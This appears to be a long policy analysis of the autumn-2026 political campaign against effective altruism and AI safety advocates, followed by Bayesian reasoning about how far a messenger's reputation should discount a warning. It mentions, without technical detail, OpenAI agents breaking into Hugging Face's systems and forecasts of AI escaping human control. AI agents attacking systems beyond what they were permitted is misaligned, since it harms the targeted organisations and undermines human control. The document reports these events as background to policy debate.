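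Two House members introduced bills on 23 July, according to The Stanford Review, a student publication. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, cited the break-in as the reason for his AI Kill Switch Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act. Five days later, 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research.

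Few people outside the field noticed until Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. On 8 September he said on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reported. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030.

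Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. RedState's *Trump: 'Sick Conspiracy' Against AI and Data Centers Only Helps China* (2026) quotes his estimate that AI had more than a 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

Coxon had little to gain financially. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He still owned shares in OpenAI (The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*), but a slowdown would be more likely to lower their value than raise it. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat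 its rivals. His warning was about what competition would lead companies to do, so it is weaker evidence of misconduct than the word "whistleblower", which he rejects, suggests.

### Amodei's essay

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that safety work needed time to keep up with what the models could do. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have done far more damage had they been more capable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

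1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Amodei did not ask for a halt. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it would not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

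Some of the criticism had nothing to do with effective altruism. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead can lose less from a slowdown than its rivals do, which is a good reason for someone else to set the limits, but not for having no limits.

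### Monday 14 September

Trump responded on Monday with several posts on Truth Social, his social network. RedState's *Trump: AI Doom Talk Mirrors Russia and Impeachment Hoaxes* (2026) reproduces three of them. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He wrote that the people spreading it had earlier spread the climate "hoax" and would turn out to be working for people without America's interests at heart. The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026) quotes another post, in which he said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

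None of the posts about AI in these two accounts mentions effective altruism. Trump blamed revolutionaries, traitors, leakers and climate activists. He also linked fear of superintelligence with opposition to data centres, which effective altruists did not start.

The Defense Department named effective altruism directly, posting a picture of Trump saluting with the words "Americanism, not effective altruism" across it. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, links to the post on X. X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID number, which for this post corresponds to about 12:30 p.m. in Washington on 14 September. The department therefore posted it on the same day as Trump's posts, and perhaps before some of them.

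The post came from an account called @DoWCTO, which apparently belonged to the department's chief technology officer. The same account shared a Fox News interview in which Emil Michael said the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Michael had negotiated with Anthropic over its contract that winter and had written the memo that Judge Lin found inadequate on 27 August. Hegseth had already used the movement's name against the company in February. The department that attacked EA most directly had therefore been fighting Anthropic in court, so the post is weak evidence of what other officials thought about the movement.

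David Sacks joined in, criticizing what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". A year earlier he had accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulation that would help it. Trump now asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The two arguments fit poorly together, because Anthropic can't be seeking the rules for profit if they would ruin it.

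By Thursday, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing an administration effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Forlini saw the culture-war language as a way to discredit a wider fear of AI before it led to legislation. In her account, the administration also opposed regulation because it feared losing ground to China and because a slowdown could hurt a stock market that AI companies had pushed up. Trump also had a personal stake. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that his 2026 financial disclosures show purchases of millions of dollars of shares in companies such as Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft.

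### The memo

On 24 September Axios reported that a memo attacking effective altruism had begun to circulate in the White House that week. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) attributes the memo to a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House, but doesn't name the adviser.

In November, AFP called it "a White House memo", but the White House did not produce it. Although its author wrote it with Trump in mind and someone in the White House thought it worth passing around, nothing in Axios's account suggests that Trump or his staff adopted it as policy.

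The memo claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", hypothetical future people over the living, and possible machine minds over Americans. It also mentioned abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", it named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network.

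Each charge is based on something effective altruists do believe. They think a foreigner's life matters as much as a citizen's, and because lives are cheaper to save in poor countries, most of their charity for people goes abroad. Some members do care about shrimp. DataRepublican, a conservative researcher who was mapping the movement that month, cites estimates by Rethink Priorities under which 32 shrimp would have the same "moral weight" as one human. She concedes that Rethink Priorities did not offer these as ratios of absolute worth. But the word "over" in the charges turns a belief in equal or partial weight into a preference for the foreigner or the animal, which few effective altruists hold.

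The claim about Amodei is also exaggerated. Published histories credit people such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill with founding the movement and give him no role in its founding. AFP calls him a key figure in its early days, which is about the strongest claim the record supports. His friends and relatives include some of its leading members, which was already well known from earlier disputes over Anthropic.

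Officials' private remarks, also reported by Axios, are more revealing. Months earlier, when some Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, White House officials had advised against it because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. According to the article, the White House and its allies saw Anthropic as a company of Biden-era liberals and "strange Californians". This looks like real dislike, so the attack on Amodei was not purely a tactic. But they disliked his politics and manner, and probably would have even if he had no connection to effective altruism.

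### Were the warnings a coordinated campaign?

The Stanford Review claimed to have found "a premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a slowdown. It cited jobs, grants, friendships and romances linking the people who had organised the employees' letter, investigated the Hugging Face attack and promoted Coxon's post. DataRepublican made a similar case.

One of the links the Review draws between the letter and EA is wrong. It runs through Steven Adler, a leader of one of the nonprofits that supported the letter, who once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute. The Review calls the institute's founder, Jason Crawford, a "fellow effective altruist", but he is a leading figure in progress studies, a separate movement that wants faster scientific and economic progress. In 2021 he posted on the EA Forum, writing from the progress side, to ask why the two movements disagreed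 about existential risk. The Review repeatedly treats having an account on the forum as a sign of membership, but Crawford's account is a record of that disagreement.

Another of the Review's claims, that Jaan Tallinn founded and now leads both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, is only partly right. Both organizations have supported Encode, the other nonprofit behind the letter, but Tallinn doesn't control both. The institute lists him as one of several founders, and its president for most of its history has been Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. Its largest known gift came from Vitalik Buterin.

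The third is accurate. According to the Review, Paul Christiano, whose organisation incubated METR, had shared a home with Amodei. Open Philanthropy disclosed this in 2017 in its record of the OpenAI grant, which says both men lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky. The August report was about OpenAI, but the tie might have mattered if METR had been judging Anthropic.

Other links on the map are better supported. Page Hedley, who leads the same nonprofit as Adler, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and later worked at Longview Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders, so the letter did have organisers with EA connections. The Review's claim that Lieu and Obernolte accepted donations from Anthropic needs qualifying. US companies cannot legally give to federal candidates, and the rankings the Review relies on normally add up gifts from employees and company PACs.

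The evidence suggests that the publicity around Coxon was coordinated. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts, including those of Encode's Nathan Calvin and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, reposted the thread within 15 minutes. Twenty-seven members of Congress also reposted it. In the Hindustan Times profile *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. He already knew some of the ideas behind AI safety, having read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and spent time among rationalists in London. But he had ignored a friend who urged him to stop working on pretraining because it could be dangerous.

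People planning an announcement usually brief a newspaper first, as companies do with their products. Advance notice to a reporter does not show that anyone invented the resignation or told Coxon what to believe. It is even harder to call the whole sequence "premeditated", because it began with an accident at OpenAI that no safety group could have arranged. Effective altruists took advantage of the accident, as campaigners of every kind do, and the Review's own evidence is consistent with this.

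### What the government did in the same weeks

The administration's actions were milder than its language, and some of them resembled what Amodei had asked for. Trump said on 14 September that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. In June the government had blocked foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their dangers are imaginary.

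| Date | Decision | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | Trump promises an "AI Force" while again calling fear of superintelligence a hoax | No |
| 25 September | After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the US announces a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence | No |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign an accord on internal controls and outside auditors | No |
| 4 October | Trump names Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force" | An appointment, not a rule for companies |

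*Trump Vows to Form 'AI Force'* (2026) reports the first of these, which seems to have become Clayton's post. Clayton was already director of national intelligence, according to Gizmodo.

The six companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Anthropic signed the agreement with the president five days after Axios reported on the memo. According to the Associated Press, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

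An outside auditor is a weaker version of Amodei's first step, since his evaluators would work inside the company all the time and could watch a model in training. The dialogue with China is a very early version of his third step. Alberto had concluded in mid-September, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that the slowdown "ain't happening" because Trump had refused it and Beijing had dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The two governments agreed to talk less than two weeks after Trump's posts, but neither agreed to slow down.

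These decisions make it unlikely that contempt for effective altruism controlled policy that autumn. The administration settled on roughly what all the industry's leaders would accept and left out everything compulsory. It had also preferred voluntary rules in June, before the campaign began. The attacks could still have helped to keep the accord voluntary, but showing that would require evidence that a stricter draft existed, or that an official dropped one because of who supported it.

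In Congress the campaign may have had a more practical purpose, because calling safety rules an EA project gives Republicans a reason not to support them. Some of Trump's supporters wanted binding rules. In May, more than 60 figures loyal to him, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, had signed a letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* found that effective altruists had played a part in the origins of Humans First, the group behind the letter, and some Trump allies suspected "astroturf". Effective altruism is an easy target for such a campaign because 70% of its members lean left, according to a 2024 survey that Forlini cites.

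Lawmakers from both parties nevertheless kept working on AI legislation. Lieu's and Obernolte's bills were before the House, and Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders had announced legislation to ban superintelligence. Amodei also kept pressing his case. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed principles for legislation, and Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that Amodei opposed broad preemption of state laws, which was one of the administration's main aims.

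### What the polls can show

Forlini thought that hostility to AI had grown since the attacks began. She cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans believed that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. A single poll can't show a rise, and the other polls from these months covered different questions. The New Republic cites a Heatmap survey on data centres, and Jamil's *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), a post on Peter Singer's newsletter, cites an Economist article on effective altruism's popularity.

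| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | August | Data centres in the respondent's community | 75% opposed |
| Politico | Reported 23 September | The risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% said at least moderate |
| The Economist | Reported 1 October | Effective altruism, among people familiar with its ideas | Majority support |
| NBC exit poll | 3 November | AI's effect on society | Two-thirds expected more harm than good |

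Only the Heatmap survey came before the campaign, and it asked about data centres, which people can oppose because of noise or electricity bills. Even identical polls before and after the campaign would not isolate the effect of the attacks, because Coxon's thread, which had more than 170 million views, Amodei's essay and Trump's posts all appeared within a week. Most people who heard officials attack effective altruism would have heard the warnings at the same time. A national average would also hide the attacks' effects if they moved Republicans one way and Democrats the other.

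A survey that asked the same people the same questions before and after 14 September would be more useful. An experiment would be better still. Half the participants would read the memo's claims, and then all of them would say whether they supported safety tests. Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey offers a baseline. Repeating its question about a short description of effective altruism would show whether opinion of the ideas had fallen, but not which of the autumn's events was responsible.

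### The movement's reply

Effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thought this was good, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Effective altruist organisations mostly responded by explaining themselves. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He saw the attention as a chance to open up, and said it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety, because global health and development had received much more money for many years.

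Singer was blunter in a column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, writing that he had at first taken the Defense Department's post for satire. He wondered how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness. He pointed to GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives, and noted that Alan Turing had warned about intelligent machines in the 1950s. Singer defends the movement's charitable work well, but he doesn't answer the complaint that a few donors have too much influence over AI policy, which people who support that charitable work may share.

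Few critics on the left defended the movement. Futrelle (2026) argued in *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in The Nation, that its excesses were "far worse" than the doomerism Trump complained of. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement as a justification for hoarding wealth.

Anthropic distanced itself from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei had told Wired in 2025 that she didn't "identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps to write the principles that guide Claude, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". In September 2026, Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* reminded readers that Askell was once married to MacAskill. The company's denials may be accurate, but each one gives critics a reason to publicize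 another personal connection to the movement.

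## How far a messenger's reputation affects a warning

Much of the September 2026 campaign against effective altruism focused on who was warning of danger from AI rather than on whether they were right. Such attacks work only if listeners trust a claim less when they distrust its source. Experiments can show whether officials respond this way, but whether that response is reasonable depends largely on how many of the people giving the warning reached their view independently.

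### Experiments that change the label

The most direct evidence on officials comes from an experiment in Canada. Carey Doberstein, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, asked provincial civil servants to rate the credibility of excerpts from real studies of the minimum wage and of a family tax policy. For half of the civil servants, he randomly switched the authors' names and left the text unchanged.

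Doberstein reports in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* that a study's rating depended heavily on who readers thought had written it. A report by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, got the lowest average rating of the minimum wage studies. When readers thought University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300%. When Doberstein credited a paper by Toronto economists to a left-leaning think tank, the odds fell by 68%. If a reader had an even chance of giving the higher rating, the university label would raise that chance to almost 80%, and the think tank label would cut it to about 24%.

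Advocacy groups ranked below think tanks. Doberstein found much the same among officials in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland, according to UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016). He published the replication as *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017). His summary gives the odds but not the number of participants, so readers can't tell from it how precise the odds are.

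These results suggest that AI safety groups would have faced some distrust even if FTX had never failed, because many of them are think tanks or campaigners. But Doberstein varied the type of author, not the funder, and none of his authors had been through a scandal.

Officials also respond to features of a messenger that have little to do with the evidence. Hawkins, in *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge*, reports a trial in which American or Peruvian students told more than 2,000 Peruvian officials about a website summarising research on development. The officials were much more interested when the students were American, but the students' gender made no difference.

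Two experiments on topics closer to AI found that the messenger made little difference, but neither used a messenger with a bad reputation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 American adults to read good news about AI's effect on the environment, bad news, or nothing. The news came from either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, bad news lowered participants' view of AI's environmental effect by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. But the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientists' authority.

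The other experiment, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), used messages about four policies. The researchers told some participants that an AI model had written the text, told others that a policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The text was the same for all three groups. The researchers planned for 1,500 participants, enough to detect a difference of about three points on a 100-point scale of support. The AI label did not make the messages less persuasive.

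The evidence on warnings of catastrophe is weaker. The research firm Engagious tested scripts on focus groups of liberals and conservatives (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, the firm replaced the three names with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and found that the new version was much more persuasive.

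Engagious also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to the versions at random, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the names. It may matter more for policy that an audience can doubt a messenger's most alarming claim and still accept his proposals. In July, Engagious's participants supported all six proposed safety measures, such as government testing and incident reporting, whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

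### Whom officials listen to

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. The legislators ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. On ethical and social questions, both parties put academics and think tanks second on average.

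The survey treated academics and think tanks as one group, although the civil servants in Doberstein's study trusted the two to very different degrees. Only about 2% of the invited legislators took part, and they answered before ChatGPT's release and FTX's collapse. The ranking is therefore a rough baseline for trust and can't show how the scandals affected that trust.

Local officials often lack the knowledge to judge claims about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 officials in spring 2022 and another 500 a year later. Some 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% between the surveys, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. FTX collapsed during that time, but ChatGPT came out in the same month,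 and few county officials probably connected a cryptocurrency fraud with AI regulation.

Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff about where their views come from. 27% said that AI tools inform their perspective on a topic, which put the tools level with experts and web searches. Experts' advice therefore competes with other sources, but the survey doesn't show which experts officials trust.

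A field experiment suggests that officials pay attention to a message's content. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails contained expert information, some told a story, and the rest described the think tank. Engagement, measured by clicks and webinar attendance, was 28% higher for expert information and 34% higher for stories than for the description of the think tank. All the emails came from the same organisation, so the experiment doesn't show how offices would have responded to a less respectable sender.

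In the other experiment, Adam Zelizer briefed about 75 legislators in a Southern state on real bills, randomly choosing four bills from a list of 16 for each legislator. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* presents his work as an optimistic account of how lawmakers use information. But Zelizer worked for a caucus of the legislators' own colleagues, which is about as trusted a source as an outsider could represent.

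The main gap in these studies is that none gave congressional staff the same AI warning under different funders' names, or measured their trust in safety groups before and after FTX collapsed. Doberstein's method would suit the first task well. Half the staff would read that Coefficient Giving had paid for a report and half that the National Science Foundation had, and any difference in their ratings would show the effect of the funder's name.

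For now, it is reasonable to guess that officials discount advice from advocates, but no one knows how much of that discount comes from effective altruism in particular.

### When the origin of a claim is evidence

Rejecting a claim merely because of its source is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. AI is equally dangerous whether the person describing the danger takes money from a charity, a rival company or a convicted fraudster. An official who could check the claim directly would not need to know who paid for it.

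Few officials can check a warning about AI themselves. Respondents to a 2026 survey of national security practitioners complained that the government can't verify what AI companies say about their models. Without its own benchmarks, the government has to take such claims "on faith rather than measurement", according to the survey report as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to check, so the reputation of the person making them matters.

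An official needs to know whether the people giving a warning would have given it even if the danger were not real. If they would have, the warning is no evidence of danger, even if they sincerely believe it. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is some evidence by this test, because he left before he owned any of its shares and would probably not have done so over a danger he doubted.

Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud at FTX is some reason to trust the judgement of effective altruism's leaders less, but it is very weak evidence about whether a computer scientist with a grant from a different donor would report a danger that isn't there.

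### Three warnings or one

Suppose an official thinks a danger has a 5% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 19. Three groups then warn her about it, and each is twice as likely to give a warning if the danger is real as if it is not.

If the three groups are independent, each warning doubles the odds. Three doublings turn odds of 1 to 19 into 8 to 19, which is a probability of 8 in 27, or about 30%. If all three groups are only repeating their common funder's view, their warnings amount to one opinion. Assuming that opinion is as informative as one independent group's warning, the odds double once, to 2 to 19, or about 10%.

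Usually she won't know whether the groups reached their views independently or copied one another. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she can average them. Assume each group would give a warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 40% of the time if it were not. Three independent groups would then all warn her with a probability of 51.2% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) if it were real and 6.4% if it were not. For three groups that copy, the figures are 80% and 40%. The averages are 65.6% and 23.2%, so the warnings are about 2.8 times as likely if the danger is real, and her estimate that it is real rises to 13%.

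| What she believes about the groups | Combined effect on the odds | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | × 8 | 30% |
| They are as likely to be copying as independent | × 2.8 | 13% |
| They all repeat one view | × 2 | 10% |
| They would give the warning whatever the facts | × 1 | 5% |

When it is unclear whether groups copied each other or reached their views independently, the weight their agreement deserves is much closer to that of copying than of independent judgment, because groups that copy always agree and independent groups often don't. Critics of the Washington network therefore have a good point that agreement among its members shouldn't carry much weight.

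But by the same arithmetic, the official should still double her estimate, from 5% to 10%, even if every group is repeating one donor's opinion. A warning from people with a terrible reputation may be worthless, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than she already thought. Critics who call the danger a hoax need evidence about AI, not just about who funded the warnings.

This example assumes that each group is twice as likely to give a warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, but nobody has measured this for real groups. If each were only 1.2 times as likely, three independent warnings would raise the estimate to 8%, and three copies of one warning would raise it to 6%. The source of the money would then hardly matter, because the warnings would be weak evidence either way.

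Groups with the same funder may have reached their views separately, without copying, before the donor chose them. The official's problem in that case is selection, because she hears from the three experts the donor looked for and not from the many others who studied the question and were unworried. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that even experts are often sceptical of research on catastrophic risk.

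Surveys of experts don't fully solve this, because somebody has to choose whom to ask. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that a large survey of AI researchers had recruited from several major conferences but not from those on AI and ethics.

How much the groups' independence matters depends on the policy. A 10% chance of catastrophe is ample reason to make companies report their safety tests, so the official would support that rule whether or not the groups were independent. But she might support a worldwide moratorium if she put the chance at 30% and oppose it at 10%.

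### Warnings from outside the network

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for research that underlies modern AI, have both warned that it could cause human extinction. Neither owes his scientific reputation to effective altruism, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger.

Suppose the official has counted the three groups as one opinion and estimates a 10% chance that the danger is real. If Hinton is also twice as likely to give a warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, his warning raises her estimate to 17%. An equally informative and independent warning from Bengio raises it to 30%, the same estimate she would have reached from the three groups alone if they had been independent.

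The two men aren't fully independent of the network or of each other. The Future of Life Institute consulted Bengio about its pause letter, and both men signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which the Center for AI Safety organised. Each could judge the claim for himself before signing, so the second warning adds some evidence. But it should add less than the first, because they know each other's arguments well.

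She also has to count experts who disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the same Turing Award, has long dismissed fears of extinction. If he is half as likely to dismiss them when the danger is real as when it isn't, his opinion cancels one of the warnings and her estimate returns to 17%.

Scientists like these probably get a better hearing than advocates, as Doberstein's results suggest. Among the general public, Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) found that 54% had at least some trust in independent scientists to make decisions about AI, while 34% had no trust at all in the heads of AI companies. But a university affiliation is a poor test of independence. Georgetown's CSET once got nearly all of its money from Open Philanthropy, so an official who trusts every university and distrusts every think tank may discount the wrong reports.

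National security practitioners are another outside source of warnings. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 of them, including retired generals, former under secretaries and people still in government. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that over half put the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI at or above the level they would accept. The survey closed the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, so that attack did not cause their alarm.

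However, the survey was not fully separate from the network. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a partnership with the Future of Life Institute, which also helped fund it. Three of the four people who wrote up the survey of local officials were affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, another group with EA funding. The network's donors therefore help fund even the research on what officials think of AI.

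Who took part and what they had already heard is a greater worry than whether the practitioners gave the answers the institute wanted. About 93% had worked on AI policy, so many had probably already heard the safety movement's arguments. Seventy percent said AI already meaningfully increased the risk from biological weapons. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said at the launch event that this was more agreement than she usually finds among people who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories. Officials who are more alarmed than these specialists may know something from intelligence work, or they may have attended the same briefings.

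Endorsements by politicians usually add even less. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI says it has briefed more than 200 parliamentarians and that over 110 lawmakers now recognise superintelligence as a national security threat (Andrea, in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*). Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads the effort, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI's account of its first 140 briefings, says the group asked lawmakers to support a prepared campaign statement. Their support shows that the group can win over legislators, which is useful politically. But if most of them learned about the danger from ControlAI, an official should count their endorsements and the group's own warning as one warning.

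A security agency can add much more to a warning when it runs its own tests, as the National Security Agency could with Claude Mythos. Agencies can't yet test a forecast that some future system will escape human control, so officials still have to decide whom to believe about that risk.

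## Timing and counterfactual tests across the cases

If the credibility view is right, the scandals' effects should be visible in when policy decisions were made, the reasons officials gave, and how advocates with no tie to EA fared. There should also be at least one decision that would probably have gone differently without the scandals.

### What followed each event

| Event | Safety measures adopted within 12 months | Safety measures dropped or blocked within 12 months |
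|---|---|---|
| FTX collapses, November 2022 | AI companies' voluntary commitments; Biden's order; the first AI safety summit | None |
| Pause letter and Time essay, March 2023 | The same three; agreement on the EU's AI Act | None, though licensing bills stalled |
| Politico reports on EA funding, October 2023 | Biden's order; the summit; the US AI Safety Institute; the AI Act | SB 1047 |
| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, November 2023 | The AI Act; Biden's memorandum on AI and national security | SB 1047 |
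| Critics attack SB 1047's sponsor, July 2024 | Biden's memorandum | SB 1047; Biden's order; the institute's name and some of its priorities |
| Leading the Future launches, August 2025 | SB 53; the RAISE Act; voluntary federal testing | Trump's December order threatens state laws |
| Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex", November 2025 | The RAISE Act; voluntary federal testing; the White House accord | The same December order |
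| Hegseth attacks Anthropic, February 2026 | Voluntary federal testing; the accord (by November) | None |
| Officials campaign against EA, September 2026 | The accord; a dialogue with China (by November) | None |

Many measures appear more than once because the twelve-month periods overlap. Still, the federal government dropped none of its main AI safety measures between FTX's collapse and Trump's return to office. The only loss in that period was Newsom's veto in California.

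In the year after the FTX collapse, effective altruism's worst scandal, safety advocates had more success in Washington than in any earlier year. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, and demand for AI rules then rose so fast that advocates could have gained influence while losing credibility. The dates can't show how much more they would have achieved with a better reputation.

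The other possible explanation is that distrust spread slowly through the government. If so, advocates should have been losing access in 2023 and 2024, but there is little sign of that. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Jason Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a coming White House action on AI. In February 2024, fifteen months after FTX's collapse, the socialist magazine Jacobin complained of an "open-door policy" for EA think tanks at the White House in *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*. Matheny had reason to play up RAND's influence and the magazine was hostile, but both thought the network still had access.

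Alternatively, distrust may have built up among Republicans, who could not act on it until they won. This explanation fits the dates, and Cruz's letters show that one senior Republican was already collecting complaints about EA's funding in 2024. But when Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, they said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas".

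Trump revoked Biden's AI safety order on his first day in office but kept Biden's 14 January 2025 order on building AI infrastructure until he replaced it in July (Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). This suggests that he objected to limits on AI more than to Biden's involvement in it.

### The reasons officials gave

If the incoming officials had been waiting to act on distrust of effective altruists, they had four obvious chances to mention it in 2025.

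| Text | Main reasons given | Mentions EA | Mentions catastrophe or loss of control | Warns of regulatory capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January order | Global dominance, innovation, ideological bias | No | No | No |
| Vance's Paris speech, February | Growth, jobs, free speech, ideological bias | No | No, but dismisses "hand-wringing about safety" | Yes |
| AI Action Plan, July | Global dominance, red tape, ideological bias | No | Yes, as subjects for research and testing | No |
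| December order | A race with adversaries, conflicting state laws, ideological bias | No | No | No |

Complaints about ideological bias appear in all four. In the January order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In Paris, Vance mocked image generators for depicting George Washington as black, according to Roll Call's transcript. This was an old quarrel with technology companies and universities over race and free speech, and the safety movement had little part in it.

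Vance came closest to attacking safety advocates, but he aimed his warning about regulatory capture at businesses, not philanthropists. He also said his approach did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window" (The Daily Signal, 2025).

Trump's foreword to The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) focuses on competition and calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's main text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says Biden's order foreshadowed "an onerous regulatory regime". But it also warns that powerful models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons, and that developers often can't explain what their models do. So the administration was willing to repeat some of the safety movement's warnings in its main statement of AI policy.

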